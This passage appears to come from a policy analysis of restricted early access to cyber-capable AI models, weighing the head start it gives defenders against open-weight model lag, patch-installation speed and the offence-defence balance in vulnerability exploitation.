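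Some respondents said that safeguards would mostly affect less skilled attackers, since sophisticated ones could probably get around them. How much this would reduce risk depends on who the dangerous attackers are. In the simplified worm calculation from the section on estimating harm, if safeguards stopped every skilled individual and nobody else, the chance of an attack in a year would fall from 14% to 8% using Halstead and Righetti's own figures for willingness. Using the specialists' figures, it would fall only from 79% to 78%, because most of the risk comes from states. Two people could therefore agree about how well safeguards work and still disagree about whether they justify the burden on defenders.

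Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough, and some argued that the open release at the end would cancel much of the benefit. Halstead and Righetti think users of popular software might take between two weeks and three months to install 90% of patches. If installation takes three months, defenders have only the first month of the head start to find flaws and write patches. If it takes two weeks, they have three and a half months. Flaws they find later than that will still be unpatched on many computers when attackers get the model.

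The survey didn't cover the policy that OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly followed, which combines safeguards for the public with continuing access for verified defenders and no planned release of the weights. By the respondents' reasoning, this should work better than the four-month policy, as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and nobody else releases a similar model.

### Four months and the open-weight lag

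Other developers eventually release similar models. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. On the institute's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind.

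DeepSeek V4-Pro may have been further behind on the longer attacks. It did worse on them than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it came out. A single range for both models doesn't show this.

The gap seems to have narrowed, since it was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities, which include much more than cyber, were similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That gap of about six months broadly agrees with the British estimate.

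The 4-to-7-month gap gives defenders about as much time as GovAI's hypothetical head start, or slightly more. It suggests that a company can delay attackers' access to similar abilities by restricting its model, but perhaps not for long. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of similar ability would have appeared between August and November 2026.

But the institute warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The estimate covers average performance on many tasks, and the gap could be much larger at the step that matters most for a worm. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The true gap could also be smaller than the institute's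 tests suggest, because it didn't adapt its test setup to get the most out of the open models.

The lag starts when a closed model comes out, even if defenders get full access later. If a company takes two months to verify a hospital's security team, a four-month lag leaves that team only two months. The estimate also doesn't show how many flaws defenders would fix in that time.

Safeguards might make the gap longer. An American official has accused Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 is good at general tasks but weak at exploits, since Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking help out of the answers. If so, the filters hindered a competitor's model as well as individual attackers. This is speculative, and Moonshot could also have spent less effort on security tasks.

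### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Supporters of open release argue that defenders benefit too. They can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own systems and keep using it without a company's permission. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder. But a developer can't recall an open model or monitor its users, and attackers can remove its safeguards.

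Halstead and Righetti think that AI will probably favour attackers at first and that the longer-term effect is unclear. They reason that AI helps both sides find flaws, helps attackers write exploits and helps software companies write patches, but does much less to get those patches onto people's computers.

Suppose a flaw affects 100 million machines, and half of the remaining unpatched machines install the patch every ten days after its release. An attacker who needs 60 days to write an exploit can reach about 1.6 million machines. One who needs 30 days can reach 12.5 million, and one whose AI model writes it in a day can reach 93 million. The patch reveals where the flaw was, so the attacker doesn't have to find it independently.

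This creates a problem for early access programmes. When defenders find and patch hundreds of flaws, they also give attackers hundreds of patches to study. Even attackers who couldn't have found the flaws themselves then know where to look. Early access helps most when the software company can install the patches itself, as with many online services, or when customers' computers update automatically.

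Halstead and Righetti expect the extra risk to be greatest in the first two weeks to three months after a more capable model comes out. Their figures for patching times are uncertain. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. In 2021, customers patched more than 92% of servers running Microsoft's Exchange email software within 23 days, but they probably hurried because attackers were already exploiting its flaws.

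Defenders can check software before selling it, which gives them a lasting advantage. If a company uses AI to remove most of the flaws from its next product, attackers never get the chance to exploit those flaws. Halstead and Righetti think this could begin to help 6 to 12 months after the AI tools become available, as new software replaces old. The four-month head start in GovAI's hypothetical would end before most customers had the safer software.

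The advantage also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its maker uses an AI model to find and fix 50 before release. An attacker's model then finds ten of the original 100. If it finds flaws at random, about five of the ten will still be unfixed. If it tends to find the same flaws as the maker's model, perhaps none will be. Two companies using similar AI models might find similar flaws, but different instructions and tools could lead them to different ones.

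Better AI could also keep finding flaws that earlier models missed, and people may use AI to write much more software that needs checking. In the long term, either attackers or defenders could therefore gain the advantage, and the outcome may differ between systems. Phones that update automatically might become safer while factories that rarely replace their computers become easier to attack.

Governments and software companies may be able to reduce the early risk without changing any AI model, because installing patches is the step that AI speeds up least. Microsoft's 2004 change to its default update settings is an encouraging precedent. A similar improvement for hospitals and factories would make any head start more useful.
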